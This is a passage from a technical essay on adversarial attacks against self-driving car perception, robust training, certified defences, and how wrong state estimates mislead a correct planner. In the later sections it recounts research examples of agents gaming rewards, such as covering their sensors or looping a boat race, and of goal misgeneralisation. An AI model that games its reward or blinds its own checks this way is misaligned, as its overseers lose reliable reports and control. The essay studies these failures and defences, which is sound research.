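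The tests used three attack methods and covered 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute detector. In 28 of them, the car recognised the altered sign in all three runs. The attack succeeded every time in the other two, giving an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car model, and one used Eykholt and colleagues' method.

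Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the difference. Once three of the four car models had detected a sign, they kept it in memory until the car passed the sign's location, even if the researchers hid the sign for a full minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently, it hides the sign on only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of approaches. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign. Under the same assumptions, an attack that works 10% of the time at each moment will succeed at least once on about 65% of approaches.

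Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one model without it resisted every attack and the model that the stickers fooled had it. Poor transfer to unfamiliar software probably matters at least as much. If so, the low success rate is weak evidence of how well the stickers would work for an attacker who buys the target car and tunes them on it. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph in bright sunshine and did not try to make the cars detect false signs.

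Most of the newest attacks lack even this kind of test. A table of camera attacks in *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists only simulators or recorded images as the data for all five physical attacks from 2024 or later.

### Easier ways to confuse a car

Nicholas Frosst, who worked on adversarial examples at Google before co-founding the AI company Cohere, doubts that anyone would go to this trouble. He told Nature (2024) that an attacker who wants to confuse a driverless car can "just take the stop sign down".

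This is a strong objection to the stop-sign scenario, in which an attacker just wants a collision at one junction. But a missing sign endangers human drivers too, and somebody is likely to report it. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti so that people would ignore them while the classifier failed. An attacker might also want to affect only automated vehicles or leave no trace, and a roadside laser or a message on a removable display would allow that. Taking down a sign also can't make a car brake for a vehicle that isn't cutting in. Simple methods such as throwing something into the road may make it brake, but they are more conspicuous.

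Frosst still considers adversarial examples important as evidence that neural networks work very differently from human perception. That point doesn't depend on whether anyone carries out an attack.

Nature reported in July 2024 that fears about altered road signs had never materialised outside the laboratory, and there appears to be no publicly documented case since. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. CSET quotes Neal Ziring, technical director of the US National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, as saying that research on detecting attacks was "far less mature" than research on carrying them out. A successful attack could also look like an ordinary perception failure, and investigators can't always explain such failures, as in the Philadelphia crash.

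## What robust training and proofs achieve for perception

Developers can make a learned detector harder to fool by attacking it during training, or they can try to prove that small changes to an image never alter the detector's output. Training against attacks gives better results on the standard tests, but a proof also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Adversarial training

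Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. The recipe that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used for CIFAR-10 is typical. One training step goes like this:

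1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random perturbation of at most 8/255 to each.
2. Hold the network's parameters fixed and run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the loss.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and compute the gradient of the loss for the parameters, using the original labels.
4. Move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The attack has to run again at every training step, because changing the parameters changes which perturbations work. With ten PGD steps, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

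Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, a common variant of the loss. It adds the loss on the unaltered image to β times the difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and perturbed images. A larger β gives robustness more weight relative to ordinary accuracy.

Training longer on the same images can make a network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the size of the parameter updates is first reduced, then falls significantly. Adding new images helps, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million generated images in addition to the dataset's 50,000 training photographs.

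Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation. But it has withstood a decade of stronger attacks, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) calls it the one notable exception among defences without proofs, since attackers eventually broke the others.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

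Networks trained this way usually make more errors on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task where this is unavoidable. Suppose an input contains 3,072 weak values that average +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, each with noise of standard deviation 1. It also contains one strong value, either +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 95% of the time.

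A classifier that adds up the weak values is right 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who can move every value by 0.1 turns their average from +0.05 into −0.05, and the classifier is then wrong 99.7% of the time. The attack only moves the strong value from 1 to 0.9, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be right 99.7% of the time without an attack and 95% of the time under one. On this task, accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate, so a classifier with 99.7% ordinary accuracy is right less than 6% of the time under attack.

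Photographs need not behave like this task, but robust networks for photographs show a similar loss of accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust networks from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the difference was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact matches in design.

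### The best results so far

The leading networks on RobustBench all date from 2024. Each is an adversarially trained network with an added step, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values around their averages. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a better ImageNet result for AdvXL, which is not in Bunzel's list.

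| Test | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RobustBench leader | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, RobustBench leader | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, RobustBench leader | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, AdvXL | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

So an attacker who knows everything about the best CIFAR-10 network can still make it misclassify about one image in four. The true figures may be slightly worse, because all of these come from AutoAttack and stronger attacks have since appeared. MeanSparse's results are also less certain because it removes small changes, which can weaken the gradient that an attack follows.

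AdvXL has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce computation, its developers trained it mostly on shrunken images with two attack steps, then briefly on full-size images with three. This took about 15 times as much computation as training the previous best network, and they estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken more than 300 times as much.

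Scale improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. A small network trained only on ImageNet classified 73.4% of unaltered images correctly and 53.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. A larger network also trained on the web pictures reached 83.3% and 68.2%. Both measures can therefore improve even if there is a trade-off between them at a fixed scale, provided developers can pay for the larger scale.

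More data without adversarial training is a less reliable remedy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A model trained on 142 million images had the lowest failure rate on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, at 9.6%. Four models trained on 22 billion captioned images failed on 16.7% to 37.5%. The models also differ in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, but it shows that a huge number of images isn't enough.

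### Could scaling reach human level?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula of the form

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains however large the network and the dataset become. Improving the quality of the generated pictures lowers B and E.

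The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The team's best network, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, took a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction thus extrapolates across a factor of nearly a billion in computation, and a better training algorithm would change it. It is most useful as evidence that scaling up the 2024 training method alone won't solve the problem.

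The 90% limit may come more from the test than from the networks. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team tried to classify these altered images themselves. They got about 64% right on average, 25 percentage points less than on the unaltered versions. If people classified all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

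With help from GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted, in some cases because the image had become ambiguous. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the attack had made the image look like a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49% and people's was an estimated 96.46%.

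The experiment shows that a budget of 8/255 is too large for small images, because a perturbation within it sometimes changes the correct answer. But the 96.46% figure isn't a measurement of human robust accuracy, because the experiment tested only three colleagues and no one had designed the perturbations to fool people.

### Perturbations outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a network mainly for the perturbations used in training. Liu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of up to 8/255 of each colour value's range. Their attack succeeded on 58.8% of images at 8/255, 80.2% at 12/255 and 99.5% at 24/255, which is about 9% of the range.

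Changing the norm can also cause many more errors. Swin-B, an ImageNet network trained against L∞ perturbations of 4/255, had a robust accuracy of 56.2% against those perturbations, 47.9% against L2 perturbations of length 2, and 23.9% against L1 perturbations of size 75. The L2 and L1 attacks make a smaller total change, since changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6.1 and an L1 size of about 2,360. But they can concentrate the change on fewer values. The L1 attack, for instance, can turn 25 pixels from black to white, a change that training at 4/255 never includes.

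AdvXL did better, with 70.4% in the L2 test and 46.7% in the L1 test, although its training included only L∞ perturbations. Large-scale training therefore gives some protection against other norms. This protection may not extend to more ordinary changes, since adversarial training made one CIFAR-10 network much worse on low-contrast pictures.

New categories cause a similar difficulty for vision-language models. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, compare two ways of making CLIP robust. The first trains it to match perturbed pictures to the right class names. This works best on the names used in training but is much weaker on new ones. The second ignores the names and minimises

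‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖²

for the worst δ, where f is the network being trained and f₀ is the original. The perturbed picture should produce the same list of internal numbers as the unaltered picture did before training. This protection carries over better to new categories but is weaker on familiar ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore train two networks side by side, one by each method, and average their parameters into a third.

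Robust networks can also help an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that, in tests on 36 networks, adversarial examples made for adversarially trained networks transferred better than those made for ordinary ones. Publishing a robust network could therefore help attackers make adversarial examples that fool other people's networks.

### Defences that act on each new input

Adversarial training is expensive, so researchers have looked for defences that process each image more carefully when it arrives.

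In input purification, an image generator cleans the picture before the classifier receives it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, added enough random noise to drown out a small perturbation, then used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, to recover a clean picture. They reported robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked the defense using the gradient through the whole cleaning process, averaged over the random noise, and robust accuracy fell to about 47%. Purification still helped, but less than first reported.

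A multi-resolution ensemble did worse. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and attached a separate classifier to many of its layers. They reasoned that an attack that fools the final layer often leaves earlier layers with roughly the right answer. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It subtracts the highest score for each layer and for each class, then uses the third-highest remaining score for each class, so no single layer can decide the answer.

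The defence did well against AutoAttack, and when a search for a cat image started from a blank picture, the result had cat-like features, as often happens with robust networks. But Zhang and colleagues found that both the random noise and CrossMax hid the gradient. In one check, they rebuilt the final layer so that every test image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

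They then attacked a CIFAR-10 version of the defence that classified 88.9% of unaltered images correctly, adding one improvement at a time:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, with CrossMax replaced by a plain average during the search | 32.6% |
| The same, with the gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

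On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.8% under the attackers' method, which used no new techniques. They tested only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. A serious bug in their first version let perturbations grow to as much as ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the attackers corrected their results.

A more recent idea is to use extra computation at inference, when a trained model answers a question. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On most tasks, attacks succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, even without adversarial training. The tests included altered pictures, but these had been made to fool other models, so they measured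 how well existing attacks transfer, not how the tested models would perform in the worst case.

OpenAI's researchers also found attacks that made a model reason less, or spend its time on useless reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning could make a model less robust if attackers had access to the chain of reasoning, because each extra step gives them something else to exploit. More reasoning can catch an answer that makes no sense in context, but it is less likely to help when the image encoder has already misrepresented a pedestrian as something plausible, such as a mailbox.

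### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also uses many noisy copies of an image, but it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with a base classifier f, usually trained on noisy images. To classify an image x, they add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run f, and repeat many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f outputs most often.

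Let pA be the probability that f chooses the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed answer can't change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this gives

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The proof works because a small shift of the image can only do limited damage to the vote. The noisy copies of x and of a slightly shifted image x + δ form two clouds that mostly overlap, so f must give similar answers on both. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, a shift of length r leaves pA at no less than

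Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ ).

In the example, a shift of 0.5 could lower pA from 99% to as little as 90.8%, and a shift of 1.16 could lower it to 50%, where another class might be equally probable. The argument holds regardless of how f is designed. It is closely related to Ford and colleagues' formula, which uses the error rate in noise to estimate how far away an error is.

If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, a certified L2 radius of 1.16 covers changes of only about 5 steps out of 255 per value. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, which lies outside that radius. At that distance, pA could be as low as 12.5%, so the proof no longer excludes an error. To certify a radius of 1.74, f would have to choose the right class on about 99.975% of noisy copies.

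Nobody can compute pA exactly either, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit from a sample. If f gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, pA is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A car could not run its detector 100,000 times on every camera frame. A larger σ would extend the radius but hide more of the picture and lower ordinary accuracy.

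On the larger pictures of ImageNet, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, certified 71% accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a picture, changes each colour value by a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. AdvXL's robust accuracy is also 71%, but its budget of 4/255 allows a perturbation about 12 times as long.

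### Proofs by network verification

Network verification analyses the network's arithmetic directly, without random noise. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input value and calculates the range of every later value, layer by layer.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, both equal to 0.5. It computes

h₁ = max(0, a − b),  h₂ = max(0, b − a),  score = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂,

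and answers "pedestrian" if the score is above zero. With a budget of 0.1, each input can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The difference a − b then lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting both upper limits gives a lowest possible score of −0.1, which fails to prove that the answer is safe.

In fact the answer is safe. The bounds combine the largest h₁ with the largest h₂, but the two can't occur together, because h₁ is largest when a is larger than b, and h₂ is largest when b is larger than a. A verifier can prove the answer is safe by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, then h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.1. The score is also at least 0.1 in the other case.

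Real networks contain thousands or millions of units like h₁ and h₂. Each unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could give about 10¹⁵ cases. Modern verifiers avoid most of these cases by tracking how each value depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds than plain intervals. They split into cases only where the bounds are still too loose. One such program, α,β-CROWN, won the annual VNN-COMP competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

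The competition gives each program a network, a property to prove and a time limit, usually of minutes. The image classifiers have mostly been much smaller than current vision models. The problems have also included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, but some of the VGG-16 problems let only a small part of the picture vary. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, because a large network with a tiny permitted change may be easier to verify than a small one with a permitted change of 8/255.

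Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this greatly reduces its accuracy. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a proved robust accuracy of 35.1% at 8/255, but it classified only 52.4% of unaltered images correctly. The best adversarially trained network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% in testing, which is only an upper bound.

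### From a ball around an image to a pedestrian

Both kinds of proof cover a ball, the set of images within a fixed distance of a given image. A car has to recognise every view of every real pedestrian, and most of those views lie far from any image its developers have tested.

Even a tiny movement can take a picture outside the certified ball. If the left half of a 32 by 32 picture is black and the right half is white, moving the edge by one pixel changes a column of 32 pixels, each with three colour values, from one extreme to the other. This shifts the picture by a distance of √96 ≈ 9.8, more than eight times the certified radius of 1.16. A person who takes a step, turns round or opens an umbrella changes the picture far more.

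A perception system could instead compute a new certificate for every frame, but a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large but smooth changes to images, for example to their colours. The classifiers gave wrong answers and still issued strong certificates for them. The proofs still held, because the altered images were outside the balls around the originals.

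Robustness within a ball also doesn't ensure that a network divides up the rest of image space as people do, though it brings some improvement. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work with small images in which people mostly sided with adversarially trained networks when these disagreed with ordinary ones. But in their own experiment, four networks with robust accuracies of 42.2% to 62.3% on ImageNet matched people's choices no better than chance.

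Researchers can precisely describe some larger sets of images. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. A rotation takes one number to describe, the angle, but no short list of numbers describes everything that can differ between two views of a pedestrian, including body shape, clothing, posture, lighting and obstructions. Nobody has written an exact description of all images that contain a pedestrian, which would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

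An image generator can stand in for the missing description. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera. They trained a generator to produce the camera's picture from the aircraft's position and heading, joined it to the steering network, and verified the two together. The inputs were positions and headings, plus a few numbers for other variation, rather than arbitrary pixel changes. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce from those inputs, but it does not show that the real camera will produce only such pictures.

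## Why a correct specification does not protect the system

The most robust networks still misread some perturbed images, so a self-driving car will sometimes plan from a wrong state estimate. This is true even if the planner makes no mistakes and the specification ranks every possible outcome exactly as the developers would.

The specification ranks outcomes in the world, but the planner has to apply it to the state estimate. Let C(s, a) be the cost of taking action a when the world is in state s. The planner doesn't know s. It has only an estimate ŝ, so it chooses

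the action a that minimises C(ŝ, a).

If the estimated state ŝ is wrong, the chosen action is the best one for a state the system is not in. The cost function C has no error to correct.

### A braking decision

Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000, braking has a penalty of 10, and braking always prevents the collision. If an obstacle is ahead with probability p, driving on has an average penalty of 1,000 × p. The car should therefore brake whenever p is above 0.01.

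An accurate detector estimates p at 0.9, which makes the expected cost of driving on 900, so the planner brakes. If a perturbation lowers the estimate to 0.001, the planner calculates an expected cost of only 1 and drives on. The perturbation changed the image but not the road, so the actual expected cost is still 900.

A stricter specification gives limited protection. If the penalty for a collision were 100,000, the car would brake at any probability above 0.0001, including the false 0.001. But it would also brake on many clear roads, because detectors rarely output probabilities below 0.0001. An attacker could also push p below the new threshold. A detector typically computes p from a raw score, and lowering p from 0.9 to 0.001 takes a drop of about 9.1 in that score. A further drop of 2.4 takes p below 0.0001, and the car again fails to brake.

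In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, with no attacker involved. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, the car's radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. Lidar then classified her as "other", then as a vehicle, alternated between the two for about a second, and then classified her as a bicycle, as unknown, and, 1.2 seconds before impact, as a bicycle again. Because the label kept changing, the tracker never determined where she was heading. Without this information, a planner can make little use of a rule against hitting people. Bloomfield and Rushby add that Uber's method of combining the sensors was particularly poor and that developers now use better methods, though nobody knows how to guarantee that those work.

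### How large the loss can be

The loss from a wrong estimate has a simple upper limit. Let Q(a) be the true value of action a in the current situation, Q̂(a) the planner's estimate of it, and e the largest error in any of these estimates. Call the best action a* and the chosen action b. The planner chose b because Q̂(b) was at least as high as Q̂(a*), so

Q(b) ≥ Q̂(b) − e ≥ Q̂(a*) − e ≥ Q(a*) − 2e.

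The choice therefore loses at most 2e, because the planner may overrate b and underrate a* at the same time. In the braking example, the estimated cost of driving on was wrong by 899, which gives a limit of 1,798. The actual loss was only 900 − 10 = 890, because the planner estimated the cost of braking correctly.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightened an earlier limit on the loss over long sequences of decisions and extended it to estimated action values like Q̂. They multiply the reward at each later step by another factor of γ, a number below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. If the estimates are within e of the truth in every state, the total loss is at most

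2e + 2eγ + 2eγ² + … = 2e / (1 − γ),

or 200e when γ is 0.99. The limit is finite, but it isn't of much practical comfort, because computing e requires the true values. Singh and Yee describe a substitute that uses the real payoffs and the real chances of moving from one state to another. A planner with a wrong state estimate would look these up for the wrong state.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

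The limit depends on the largest error, but most tests of perception report an average. Suppose a detector is exactly right on 999,999 frames out of a million and outputs 0.001 instead of 0.9 on the remaining one. Its average error in the cost of driving on is about 0.0009, but the planner loses 890 on the bad frame. If bad frames occur at random, the average loss per frame is also about 0.0009, so average accuracy is a reasonable guide to ordinary driving, but not to driving when an attacker can produce the bad frame at will.

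Averages also mix errors that matter with errors that don't. Standard detection scores penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as a missed car 10 metres ahead, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. They instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at constant speed in the car's path, the required deceleration is

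v² / (2 × (R − v × t)),

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. At 15 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object 50 metres away requires about 2.5 m/s², which is moderate braking. At 10 metres the figure is about 20 m/s², roughly twice what a car can do in an emergency. On two collections of driving data, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues had chosen for a critical error.

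Better detection can even lead to worse decisions. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector at low and high resolution and passed the results to a simple braking controller. On 3,376 frames of street footage, the higher resolution changed the controller's loss in only 273. Across all the datasets and planners they tested, between 34% and 62% of the changes that affected the loss made it worse. In one frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the other had missed, but the software that estimates positions from the image wrongly placed it in the car's path, so the controller braked hard. The study scored each frame separately, so it doesn't show how often such errors would cause trouble over a whole drive.

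Large errors can also be harmless. If the detector had reported 0.2 instead of 0.9, the estimated cost of driving on would have been wrong by 700, and the car would still have braked. More generally, a planner only needs to compare actions correctly in the situations that matter, not to estimate values accurately everywhere. In *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) prove that the loss from decisions can therefore shrink faster than the error in the estimates as data accumulate. This helps explain why systems with imperfect perception often work well. But the theorem is about average loss over the situations a system normally meets, while an attacker looks for the rare errors that are large and also reverse a comparison.

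### Flawed objectives and misgeneralised goals

A system can also cause harm because its developers gave it the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues separate this from harm caused by a system that has the correct objective and would behave well if its beliefs were perfect. In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification (stating what the system should do), robustness (making it do so even under disturbance) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). CSET uses the same three categories, and perception failures fall under robustness.

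*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests agents for robustness and specification problems separately, using small simulated worlds. Each world has a reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers want. If the two are identical, any failure is a robustness problem. In one world of this kind, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava, and the researchers then shift the crossing by one square. If the reward and the score differ, the problem is one of specification. In a boat race, for example, the agent earns as much by moving back and forth over one marker as by completing laps.

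Giving the system the true state of the world would fix a perception failure, if the planner can use that information. The boat's problem would remain, because the agent already has the boat's correct position.

A correct specification also does not prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained with a correct reward learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. Its perception worked and the reward was correct, but it had learned to follow its partner. When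 the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a loss of capability rather than a wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues argue that a wrong goal can do more harm than a breakdown, because the system pursues it competently. The agent that followed the bad bot ended with a large negative reward, while one that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. A working planner can act just as competently on a false perception. When the camouflage designed by Ju and colleagues made a parked car appear to cut in, the simulated planners braked promptly, as they should for a car that really was cutting in. An explicit planner with a written objective has no learned goal that could misgeneralise, but it needs a correct state estimate as much as a learned planner does.

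### When the specification depends on a detector

So far the specification has been a statement about the world, and perception has only supplied the facts. The two are harder to separate for an instruction such as "hit nobody", because a program needs some way to decide what counts as a person.

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) splits the requirement not to run over pedestrians into two parts. The car must detect all pedestrians, and it must avoid all the pedestrians it has detected. Engineers can write the second part in terms of positions and distances, but the first would need an exact description of pedestrians, which nobody has. The paper instead states the requirement for simulated images, where the number and positions of pedestrians are simulator settings and "pedestrian" means whatever the simulator draws as one.

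Defining "pedestrian" in words doesn't solve this. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) counts everyone in the road as a pedestrian except riders and people inside vehicles. This includes the woman in Tempe, who was walking her bicycle. But a program that applies the definition must first recognise people, roads and riders. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that rules can only partially specify what a pedestrian is. In practice a trained detector does the labelling, so the cost of 1,000 applies to hitting anything it labels a person.

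One can argue that such a system is still well specified. Its developers meant the specification to refer to actual people, and the detector only provides evidence about where they are. If the detector misses someone, the evidence was wrong, and the remedy is a better detector.

The opposing argument is that the program contains the detector's label, not the developers' intention, so what it minimises differs from what they want on exactly the inputs the detector gets wrong. Leike and colleagues treat a similar case as a specification problem. Their agent is supposed to water tomatoes but is rewarded for the number that look watered. It can put a bucket over its head that makes every tomato look watered, and earn the maximum reward while the plants dry out. Amodei and colleagues likewise classify a cleaning robot that disables its own vision to avoid finding any mess as an example of a badly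 designed objective.

Which description fits depends on how the planner calculates penalties, and this can change what the car does. Suppose the car is about to drive into glare where its detector will detect nobody, and that there is a person ahead 2% of the time in such places. If the planner penalizes hits on detected people, it calculates no penalty for driving on. A planner that penalizes hits on people, detected or not, includes the 2% chance and calculates an expected penalty of 20, so it brakes, which has a penalty of 10. It is therefore better to write the specification in terms of the world, rather than the detector's output, wherever possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes designs of this kind, with a mathematical model of how the system affects the world and a separate statement of which effects are acceptable.

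This precaution does not help against a single perturbed image. If the detector reports a probability of 0.001, both planners drive on, because the one whose objective refers to actual people has no other information about them. The flaw in the detector-based objective becomes more serious when a planner uses a learned model to score many imagined futures, since the search may then select futures that the model wrongly scores highly.

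### How far stated uncertainty helps

The planner in the braking example already uses uncertainty. If the detector reported only its best guess, it would report "no obstacle" when the probability of an obstacle was 0.05, and the car would drive on at an expected loss of 50. Given the probability itself, the planner brakes, at a loss of 10. Such a system can act safely on weak evidence, provided that the probabilities are well calibrated.

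Engineers usually check this by measuring calibration. Of all the scenes given a probability of 0.001, about one in a thousand should contain an obstacle. Like accuracy, calibration is an average over ordinary inputs. If an attacker suppresses the estimate only when an obstacle is likely, 90% of the attacked scenes marked 0.001 may contain one, even though the detector passed its calibration test. A separate uncertainty output is no safer by default. If a network computes it from the same image, it also has a gradient, and an attacker can search for a perturbation that hides the obstacle and keeps the stated uncertainty low.

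A planner could allow for this by assuming that its estimate may have been tampered with. Let q be the probability that the true figure is 0.9 and an attack has lowered it to 0.001. The planner should then use

p = (1 − q) × 0.001 + q × 0.9,

which passes the braking threshold of 0.01 once q is just over 1%. So a slight suspicion is enough to make the car brake. But if the planner held this suspicion all the time, it would brake on every clear road. The suspicion has to rise only when an image really has been altered, and that requires a reliable detector of altered images.

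Planning for the worst case is easier when the error has a known limit. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that relies on an inaccurate GPS position and may hit a wall. If the position is never wrong by more than three metres, a planner that keeps more than three metres from the wall is safe, whatever caused the error. A model that assigns fixed probabilities to sensor errors does not give this protection, because an attacker can choose the most harmful error every time.

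Zhang and colleagues studied agents whose observations an attacker can alter within a set limit, while the true state and the reward stay the same. They proved that the attack lowers the agent's expected total reward by at most a constant α times the largest change that an allowed alteration can cause in the agent's action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, although the best and worst possible totals are only 200 apart. The theorem therefore rules out the largest possible loss only if the probabilities change by less than about 1%.

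The result still suggested a useful training method, which penalises agents for changing their actions when an observation changes slightly. It made agents considerably more robust in the team's tests and in several cases improved their performance when there was no attack. A car, though, should act differently on an empty road than on an occupied one. If a small perturbation can make the detector confuse the two, a planner that acts the same way on both must either brake when the road is empty or fail to brake for a person.

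## Explicit search guided by a learned evaluator

A system with a perfect state estimate can still choose badly if a trained model judges its options. In one common design, people write the search procedure by hand, but the procedure depends on a learned evaluator, a trained model that gives each option a score. In its simplest form, the search has three steps:

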